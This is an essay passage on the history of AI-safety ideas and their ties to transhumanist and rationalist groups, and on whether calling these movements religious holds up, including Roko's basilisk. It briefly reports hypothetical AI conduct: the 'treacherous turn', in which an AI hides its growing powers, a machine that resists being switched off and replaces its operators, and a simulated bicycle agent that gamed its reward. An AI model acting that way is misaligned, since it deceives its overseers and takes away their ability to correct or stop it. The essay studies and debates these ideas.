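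Torres has replied that they never meant to include everyone who identifies with one of the letters, such as effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals. This restriction is sensible, but Torres had defined a TESCREAList in Truthdig as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". An effective altruist who reads LessWrong for advice on reasoning would fit that definition.

### From expansion to survival

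In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier describes a less uniform inheritance, distinguishing libertarian, liberal and conservative ways transhumanists have imagined the posthuman future. In the libertarian version, change is revolutionary, while in the liberal one, progress comes gradually through the ethical use of enhancement. The conservative version is mainly about reducing risks so that intelligence and civilisation survive in the long term.

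These labels fit the Extropians, the World Transhumanist Association and Bostrom's later work fairly well. Bostrom hopes people will become posthuman, and he is "conservative" in the sense that he wants to conserve their chance of doing so. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. By that definition, it could be a catastrophe if humanity survived for a million years but never advanced beyond its present condition, even though most people would call that a success.

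Taillandier's account explains a change that the label TESCREAL tends to hide. From 1990 to 2010, the people and many of their hopes stayed the same, but their practical advice nearly reversed. Max More's principle of Boundless Expansion encouraged people to press ahead, while researchers who study existential risk advise them to check first whether they are about to lose everything. Knowing that an organisation descends from the Extropians is therefore not enough to predict which advice it will give.

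### The ideas before the lists

The best evidence that concern about AI risk predates these groups comes from inside the AI safety movement. Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk while he was running the Singularity Institute. The timeline, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), starts with Samuel Butler, an English writer who predicted in 1863 that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on Earth and recommended destroying every machine. By 1951, Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control. Muehlhauser wanted the history to reduce "unwarranted hero worship", even though he might have raised more money by presenting his colleagues as the first to have these ideas.

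Many of the ideas that list members made famous have earlier versions in the timeline:

| Idea | Earlier version | Version by a list member |
|---|---|---|
| Give a superintelligent machine the aim of serving people | I. J. Good, 1959 | Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, from about 2000 |
| Rivalry between nations leads to one supreme machine | Cade, 1966 | Bostrom's singleton, 2005 |
| Machines may inherit a world in which nobody is conscious | Good, 1970 | Bostrom's Disneyland without children, 2014 |
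| An AI may hide its growing powers until it can win | Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | Bostrom's "treacherous turn", 2014 |
| Build the machine, then ask it what is right | Good, 1982 | Yudkowsky's argument about the Powers, 1996 |
| Hurry to build AI because other dangers are coming | Moravec, 1988 | Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology, 1999 |

The timeline shows who wrote something first, but not whether later writers had read it, so some of the similarities may be coincidences. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a good example from the historian Henry Adams. In the early 1900s, Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction is very close to the Singularity, but there is no sign that Vinge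 got the idea from him.

Fisher and Severini think the Singularitarians had a profound influence on how experts imagine human-level AI. Bostrom and others avoided the movement's language because it sounded mystical, but Fisher and Severini think he kept some of its belief that history is heading toward a particular outcome. Muehlhauser credited the Extropians list with "many important new ideas" that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed. He did not name the ideas, and his timeline stops in 1993.

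The lists invented fewer of the ideas than their admirers suppose, but they kept enough people talking for long enough to find donors and start institutions. Good's career suggests why that mattered. In 1970 he explained that people couldn't rely on switching off an ultraintelligent machine, because it might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and then replace them with robots. He called for an association to study the problem and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Nobody seems to have started one until the Singularity Institute in 2000, and its founders at first wanted to build such a machine.

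### The machine-learning strand

Other parts of AI safety began as ordinary engineering. In 1998 two Danish researchers, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal by rewarding it for moving towards the goal. They forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles and collected a reward on each lap. Anyone who trains programs with rewards will eventually run into this problem, even if they have never heard of superintelligence.

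By the 2010s such programs were powerful enough for researchers to worry about larger accidents. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase it was never told to avoid. They cited Bostrom on superintelligence, but said that researchers could study accidents without assuming such extreme cases. This agenda appealed to people who disliked talk of Powers and Singularities. But one of the six, Paul Christiano, had written for LessWrong and worked with Yudkowsky's institute, so the agenda was not wholly independent of the earlier groups.

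Christiano also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use to train chatbots. In a 2017 experiment, he, Jan Leike and others showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. A separate program learned to predict their choices by scoring the robot's behavior, and the robot learned to do what scored highly. After about 900 judgments, the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had given it a formula for one.

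Ough points out that both Leike and Christiano had spent time at Bostrom's institute. This may explain why they worked on the problem, but their method came from machine learning, where Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had used people's approval to train programs almost a decade earlier. Good and Yudkowsky had both wanted machines to serve people, but neither had explained how to train a neural network to do it.

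### Who thought of the paperclips?

A paperclip maximiser is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It destroys humanity because people are made of atoms it can use. Bostrom made it famous, and Ough credits him with the idea. Aaronson, a computer scientist, explained it in connection with Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky believes he thought of it first, and Sandberg thinks it may have been his.

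The earliest known public mention of the paperclip example is in a message from Yudkowsky to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He refers in passing to an AI whose only goal is making paperclips, and doesn't explain the example or present it as new. Bostrom's version appeared in a paper for a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and the paper was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky was first in public by about five months, but people write conference papers well before they present them, so Bostrom may already have had the example in March.

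Yudkowsky remembers an earlier and fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody appears to have found it, and a search of the Extropians and SL4 archives found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. An older version of LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* page said the idea came up in conversations between the two men around 2003, while a later version credits Yudkowsky's post to the list.

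Bostrom and Yudkowsky also draw different lessons from the paperclip example. In Bostrom's paper, well-meaning programmers give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky now says he meant that an AI's training might leave it with a goal nobody chose, which tiny shapes resembling paperclips happened to satisfy best. His 2003 message doesn't say this, so we can't confirm from the archive that he had it in mind at the time.

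The general idea is older than the paperclip example. Yudkowsky had already written about the shoe-making machine and, in *Creating Friendly AI*, about a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A standard AI textbook credits a similar story about the Riemann hypothesis to Marvin Minsky. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites *Creating Friendly AI*, though not for the paperclips. So there is good evidence that Bostrom had met the general idea in Yudkowsky's work, but no evidence about who came up with the paperclips. We can't find out unless somebody discovers an old draft or private email.

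### Telling influence from resemblance

A citation is the best evidence that AI safety took an idea from these groups' mailing lists, and a personal connection is weaker evidence. Both count for less if the later writer could have taken the idea from an equally good source elsewhere.

Odd details can also be evidence of borrowing. If two pupils both write that 7 × 8 is 54, a teacher will suspect copying, because pupils working separately are more likely to agree on the right answer, 56. Suppose there is an even chance that a writer borrowed from the lists, and that any borrower would repeat the idea or phrase being checked. If 80 percent of independent writers would have thought of the same idea, finding it in the writer's work raises the chance of borrowing only to 56 percent (1 ÷ 1.8). If 1 percent of them would have used the same strange phrase, finding it raises the chance to 99 percent.

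The idea of an intelligence explosion is weak evidence of the mailing lists' influence on AI safety. Good had described it by 1959, and a researcher who mentions it today may have learned of it from him, Vinge or a film.

The orthogonality thesis is much easier to trace to these groups. Bostrom, who had been a member of the list, named the thesis and quoted Yudkowsky in the paper that introduced it, so the connection is documented. Its vocabulary is also distinctive. When the economist Bryan Caplan replied to a list of Yudkowsky's main claims about AI (Econlib, 2016), he agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the other statements of the thesis too full of jargon to know whether he agreed. Almost anybody could have the basic idea, and robots killed their makers in a Čapek play staged in 1921. But a researcher who calls it "orthogonality" almost certainly got the word,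 directly or indirectly, from Bostrom.

The idea of existential risk passes the test too. Other philosophers had written about human extinction, including John Leslie in *The End of the World* (1996), but Bostrom's definition also counts the loss of a posthuman future, a transhumanist concern. The idea reached AI safety through his institute and through Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) made it popular. Many people now use the term to mean only extinction, leaving out the most transhumanist part of Bostrom's definition.

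The problem of badly chosen rewards mostly did not come from these groups. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into it in their own experiment, when their simulated bicycle went round in circles, and researchers have since kept finding new cases in their own work. People from the rationalist movement made an important contribution by helping to persuade researchers that the same mistake could be fatal in a much more capable machine.

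## Is religion the right word for it?

The case for calling these movements religious also rests mostly on resemblance. Hardly anyone claims that Moravec or Yudkowsky got his forecasts from a church. Some scholars who call the movements religious mean that the forecasts follow the plot of an old religious story. Others mean that the ideas do for their holders what religion does for other people, or that writers in a Christian culture reproduced its beliefs without noticing. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

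### An apocalypse with computers

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2010) calls the vision of the future in Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books "Apocalyptic AI". In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, good people suffer in a corrupt world. God has already decided to end it soon, and the faithful will live forever in a new kingdom, in purified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's books, the problem is a body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Evolution takes God's role, uploaded minds live forever in cyberspace, and the dead return as simulations. Both men treat this outcome as inevitable and good.

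Geraci compared this with Japan, where Shinto allows manufactured objects, as well as trees and rivers, to be sacred. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for robots when Japanese factories first installed them. He concluded that a country's religion affects how people receive robots, and that the Western story is not the only possible one.

If Jewish and Christian tradition supplied the story, people from other traditions should tell it less often, unless they picked it up from Western books. Japan fits this prediction, but one country is weak evidence. Many independent versions from other traditions would count against Geraci. In 2024 the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western colleagues in warning, in the journal Science, that people might lose control of AI. His warning doesn't settle the question, because he and his colleagues read the same research.

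Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, mostly through websites, and found that 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, though they didn't necessarily believe what they read. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed Apocalyptic AI's claims before.

His label fits AI safety less well than it fits Moravec. God's victory in the Book of Revelation is certain, whereas Yudkowsky predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone if somebody builds it, and he asks governments to make sure nobody does. An engineer makes the same kind of prediction when warning that a dam will burst unless someone repairs it. Yudkowsky's version also has no faithful minority who survive.

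### Religion without a church

The anthropologist Beth Singler calls some of this thought "implicit religion", a term she took from Edward Bailey, who studied religious behaviour in secular life. *Implicit Religion*, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, gives three definitions, none of which requires a god: commitments, "integrating foci" (whatever holds a life or a group together), and "intensive concerns with extensive effects". According to the Christian Research Association's *Edward Bailey and Implicit Religion*, critics have long found the idea too vague to be very useful, and a devoted football supporter could probably meet all three definitions.

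The third definition does allow a test. If people said the world might end within a few years and carried on exactly as before, their concern would have no extensive effects. The blog post *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) claims that none of the "AI End-Time Doomers" have changed their lives. Daniel Kokotajlo is a counterexample. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth.

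But a sacrifice like Kokotajlo's shows only that he meant what he said. A better test would compare people who worry about AI with equally active campaigners against nuclear weapons. If the two groups were equally devoted, "implicit religion" would just mean caring a great deal about something.

Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, start from experience instead. They use the psychologist William James's account of mystical states, which are hard to put into words, feel like knowledge, pass quickly and seem to come from outside. They suggest that even a video conference might be an early transhumanist ritual, because the participants leave their bodies behind. The argument needs evidence that transhumanists have such experiences more often than other people, or that the experiences play a larger part in their lives.

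### Beliefs inherited from Christianity

Émile Torres, who grew up in an evangelical family, has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres told RNS that the Singularity resembles the Rapture, AI catastrophe resembles the final judgment, and cryonics offers a kind of resurrection. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, recalls a friend who joked around 2002 that there is no God, but that he had never said there wouldn't be one in the future. Epstein later thought of the joke as a premonition of Levandowski's AI church.

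If people inherit these patterns from Christianity, those from religious homes should find the ideas more attractive than those from secular homes. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 84.2 percent of those who answered the question had no religious beliefs, and 29.9 percent came from families without any. These figures don't test the claim, because they don't show whether readers from secular families worried less about AI. Torres's own history fits the theory. Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, so in his case the inheritance would at least have been less directly Christian.

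Everybody in the West may absorb Christian ideas, whatever their parents believed. If so, no survey of Western families could count against the theory, and it could be tested only by comparing cultures, as Geraci does.

### Roko's basilisk

Critics who call the rationalists religious nearly always mention Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong user named Roko posted in July 2010. It grew out of a puzzle in decision theory in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, you get more by defecting. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice, so cooperating gets you $10 and defecting gets you $1.

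Yudkowsky had proposed a decision theory under which players cooperate in such cases. In principle, they can cooperate even if they live at different times and never communicate, as long as each can accurately predict the other's decision.

Roko asked whether threats could work the same way. A future AI that wanted what is best for humanity would want to exist as early as possible, because people die every day that it could have saved. If people in 2010 could predict that it would punish anyone who knew about the danger from AI and gave less than all their spare income to reducing it, they might give more. So the AI might decide to be the kind of AI that carries out the punishment. Only people who had thought about the argument could make this prediction, which would put them in particular danger. This is why the argument is called a "basilisk", after a mythical reptile that kills with a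 glance.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons like this. Many retellings, including Singler's, leave out his conclusion and describe the basilisk mainly as a reason to help create the AI.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, then deleted the post and banned the subject. *Don't Read This Post* (2016), which contains Singler's summary of a conference paper, quotes an announcement in which he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. The announcement ended with "As we used to say on SL4: KILLTHREAD", a command from his old mailing list. According to Singler, Yudkowsky stepped in within four hours, and the ban lasted more than five years.

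Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* connected the thought experiment to older religious arguments, especially the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Pascal argued that believers gain eternal happiness if God exists and lose very little if he doesn't, so it is sensible to believe even if God's existence is unlikely. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, Singler said it was interesting that an openly secular community was "adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". Some forum members had noticed this too, and joked that they had first heard of the basilisk in Sunday school.

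Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk both rely on a threat so large that it outweighs its small probability. The same objection works against both, since some other god might punish people who believe only out of self-interest, and some other AI might punish people who helped its rival. But the basilisk can hurt people only if somebody builds it, whereas nothing people do affects whether Pascal's God exists. Pascal also wanted his readers to convert, while Roko wanted his to refuse to give in to the threat.

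*Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki, advises readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can predict each other but can't communicate. The joke conveys the episode's tone, but you don't need religious belief to follow the game with the $10 prizes, and the copy's choice doesn't depend on faith.

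According to *Roko's Basilisk* on LessWrong, most of the site's members rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did earlier would use resources and couldn't change the past. The AI would benefit most if people believed its threat but it never carried it out, so people would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to be sure it wasn't bluffing.

In a different discussion, Yudkowsky described a way to discourage threats. Suppose he and another person can share $10. He considers $5 each fair, but the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if he refuses. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person would get slightly less than $5 on average (6 × 5/6 = 5) and gain nothing from the threat.

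In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's version was right. He feared that some other version might work, and he saw no benefit in reading about it. He was shocked that Roko, who did believe the idea was dangerous, had posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish. The ban made the idea famous, and outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's members believed the idea.

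His original comment mostly supports this explanation. He wrote that he doubted anyone knew enough to put themselves in danger. He also told readers, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, which suggests he took the general danger seriously.

So the basilisk was never a doctrine of the forum, and its members behaved much as sceptics would. The episode is better evidence about authority, since one man's judgement kept a subject off the site for years. The ban also made it hard for members to explain publicly why they thought the argument was wrong. Secular institutions suppress information too. Scientific journals, for example, have debated whether to withhold details of dangerous viruses, but an editor usually consults several experts before deciding.

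### What the fieldworkers found

In March 2016 Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference that a student philosophical society organised at a British university. About 60 people came, mostly young white men. She took part in the discussions and joined a session for newcomers. One speaker wanted to use technology to phase out suffering, and told the academics present that writing articles was not enough. The society hoped to find a single rule that could guide all ethical decisions. When Singler said that this sounded rather like talk of a deity, the organisers strongly denied it.

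She thought they might be using religious patterns without realising it. That is possible, but asking them was a weak test of the theory if their agreement would have supported it and their denial doesn't count against it.

Singler studied LessWrong mostly by reading it without joining in. She found hope at the conference and despair on the forum, and thought anxiety lay behind both. People at the conference were anxious about the current state of the world, while people on the forum were anxious about what a future AI might do to them. She suggested that AI frightens people partly because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. Her observations show how some people talked, but one student conference and one notorious thread can't show how common these attitudes are.

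*Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* (Singler and Eiviler, 2025) reviews Singler's later work, including a study of social media users who said they felt "blessed by the algorithm". Some were pleased that their videos had found an audience, and others drove for companies like Lyft. Singler thinks people use religious language for AI because it is the most familiar way to talk about something they can't explain. This is plausible, and it means that religious vocabulary alone is poor evidence of religious belief.

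Farman objects that reading transhumanism as a version of Christian apocalypse misses what is new about it. His own research on cryonics deals with the frozen dead, whose status is a puzzle for secular law. He also describes Anya Bernstein's study of Russian transhumanists, who are less individualistic than American ones and care more about family. Both the Russians and the Americans hope for immortality while constantly worrying about the end of the world. Jenny Huberman compares transhumanists with the Ojibwa, a North American people for whom powerful nonhuman beings can also be persons.

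This research makes a single Christian origin less likely. The Russians and Americans want similar technologies but have different ideas about who those technologies are for. Bernstein traces the Russian movement partly to cosmism and Soviet science.

### Does the likeness matter?

An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares warnings about AI with older prophecies of doom, and infers that policymakers should give the warnings less weight. This doesn't follow, because a warning can resemble an old prophecy and still be correct. People had imagined the world ending in fire for thousands of years before physicists built the hydrogen bomb, and the bomb was still dangerous. We have to examine AI itself to find out whether it is dangerous. Geraci left open whether Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, and Singler said her paper would not debate whether Roko's argument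 was valid.

A prediction's resemblance to a religious story is a good reason to check it for bias. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that religious narratives distort estimates of the risk from AI, especially since nobody can observe human extinction and report back. Suppose such stories make people triple the odds of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 30 percent should then reduce it to 12.5 percent (odds of 3 to 7 become 1 to 7), which is still far too high to ignore.

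Defenders can also point out that these groups changed their minds. Yudkowsky gave up his belief that a superior mind would be good, and an institute founded to build superintelligence now campaigns against building it. Religious people change their minds too, but Yudkowsky changed his because he found a fault in his own argument.

Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, see AI as a millenarian project, one that promises a transformed world, because human-level AI "always seems to be in the future". Yudkowsky's early forecasts fit this pattern, since the Singularity did not come by 2010. More recently, however, expected dates have moved closer, whereas groups whose prophecies keep failing usually have to postpone them. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later the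 date was 2047.

Finally, the defenders point out that members of these groups have themselves warned about cultishness since the 1996 quarrel over "Singularity-worship". The warnings show that members understood the danger, but they don't prove that the groups avoided it.

### Group habits

A group can be right about the world and still treat its members badly. If a preacher correctly predicts a flood, his followers are right to build a boat, but he may exploit them while they build it.

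In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan investigated perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that had formed inside the rationalist community. Members of two of them came to believe they were dealing with demons. Brennan found that rationalist groups tended to work well when members wrote papers, learned to program or otherwise dealt with the outside world, and to go wrong when members spent very long hours discussing psychology and the group itself.

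Brennan has also suggested that people become rationalists less because they are good at thinking than because they distrust authority and want to work things out for themselves. Such people will be open to unpopular ideas, whether or not they are true. This helps to explain why a movement devoted to better reasoning could produce groups that reasoned badly.

The worst case is the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the rationalist movement. The journalist Max Read's newsletter, Read Max, links them to at least six murders since 2022. A few violent people are poor evidence about a movement with thousands of peaceful members. The half a dozen groups Brennan discusses are harder to dismiss, and it took someone inside the movement to describe how they went wrong.

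Certainty is a separate problem. Yudkowsky has reportedly put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent. Someone who makes 200 forecasts with that much confidence should be wrong about only one, and nobody has been able to check 200 forecasts about superintelligence. His arguments may be good, but they can't justify that much precision, and followers who adopt his number have even less reason to trust it.

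### The charge in current politics

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds "magical thinking" and religiosity in ideas about superintelligence, and criticises researchers on existential risk for studying AI while neglecting disasters with more evidence behind them. His complaint about priorities is reasonable. He also argues that a program with a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that, since a machine might seek power only because power helps it calculate more digits of pi.

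The religion charge became much more serious in April 2026, when a man threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco before dawn. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old shortly afterwards outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. In a podcast interview that January, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence.

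As RNS reported, Marc Andreessen wrote the same day that people who preach for "an apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction" and put some of the blame on accelerationists.

The comparison with Manson is unfair. Manson sent members of his group to kill people, while Yudkowsky has called for laws and treaties and doesn't command the strangers who read his work. His position also gives a practical reason to oppose attacks on executives, because harming one would leave every other company free to continue. Still, anyone who tells a large audience that a few companies are about to kill everyone should expect some listeners to be unstable, and has a duty to keep repeating that violence is wrong and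 would not help.

The two sides now accuse each other of fanaticism, which Epstein compares to fighting between denominations. He told RNS that each side is so confident that its view of AI "justifies almost anything". Torres has described the two sides as members of one family who agree about nearly everything else. The philosopher Seth Lazar finds Torres and Gebru's TESCREAL thesis "highly polemical" and thinks it ignores other strands in the history of AI.

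Brennan accepts part of the comparison, remarking that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran". Brennan has friends at Anthropic and has often been to parties where about half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct. People divided by such a belief don't usually keep socializing. But their disagreement is about what particular machines will do, so events could settle it, unlike most disputes between denominations.
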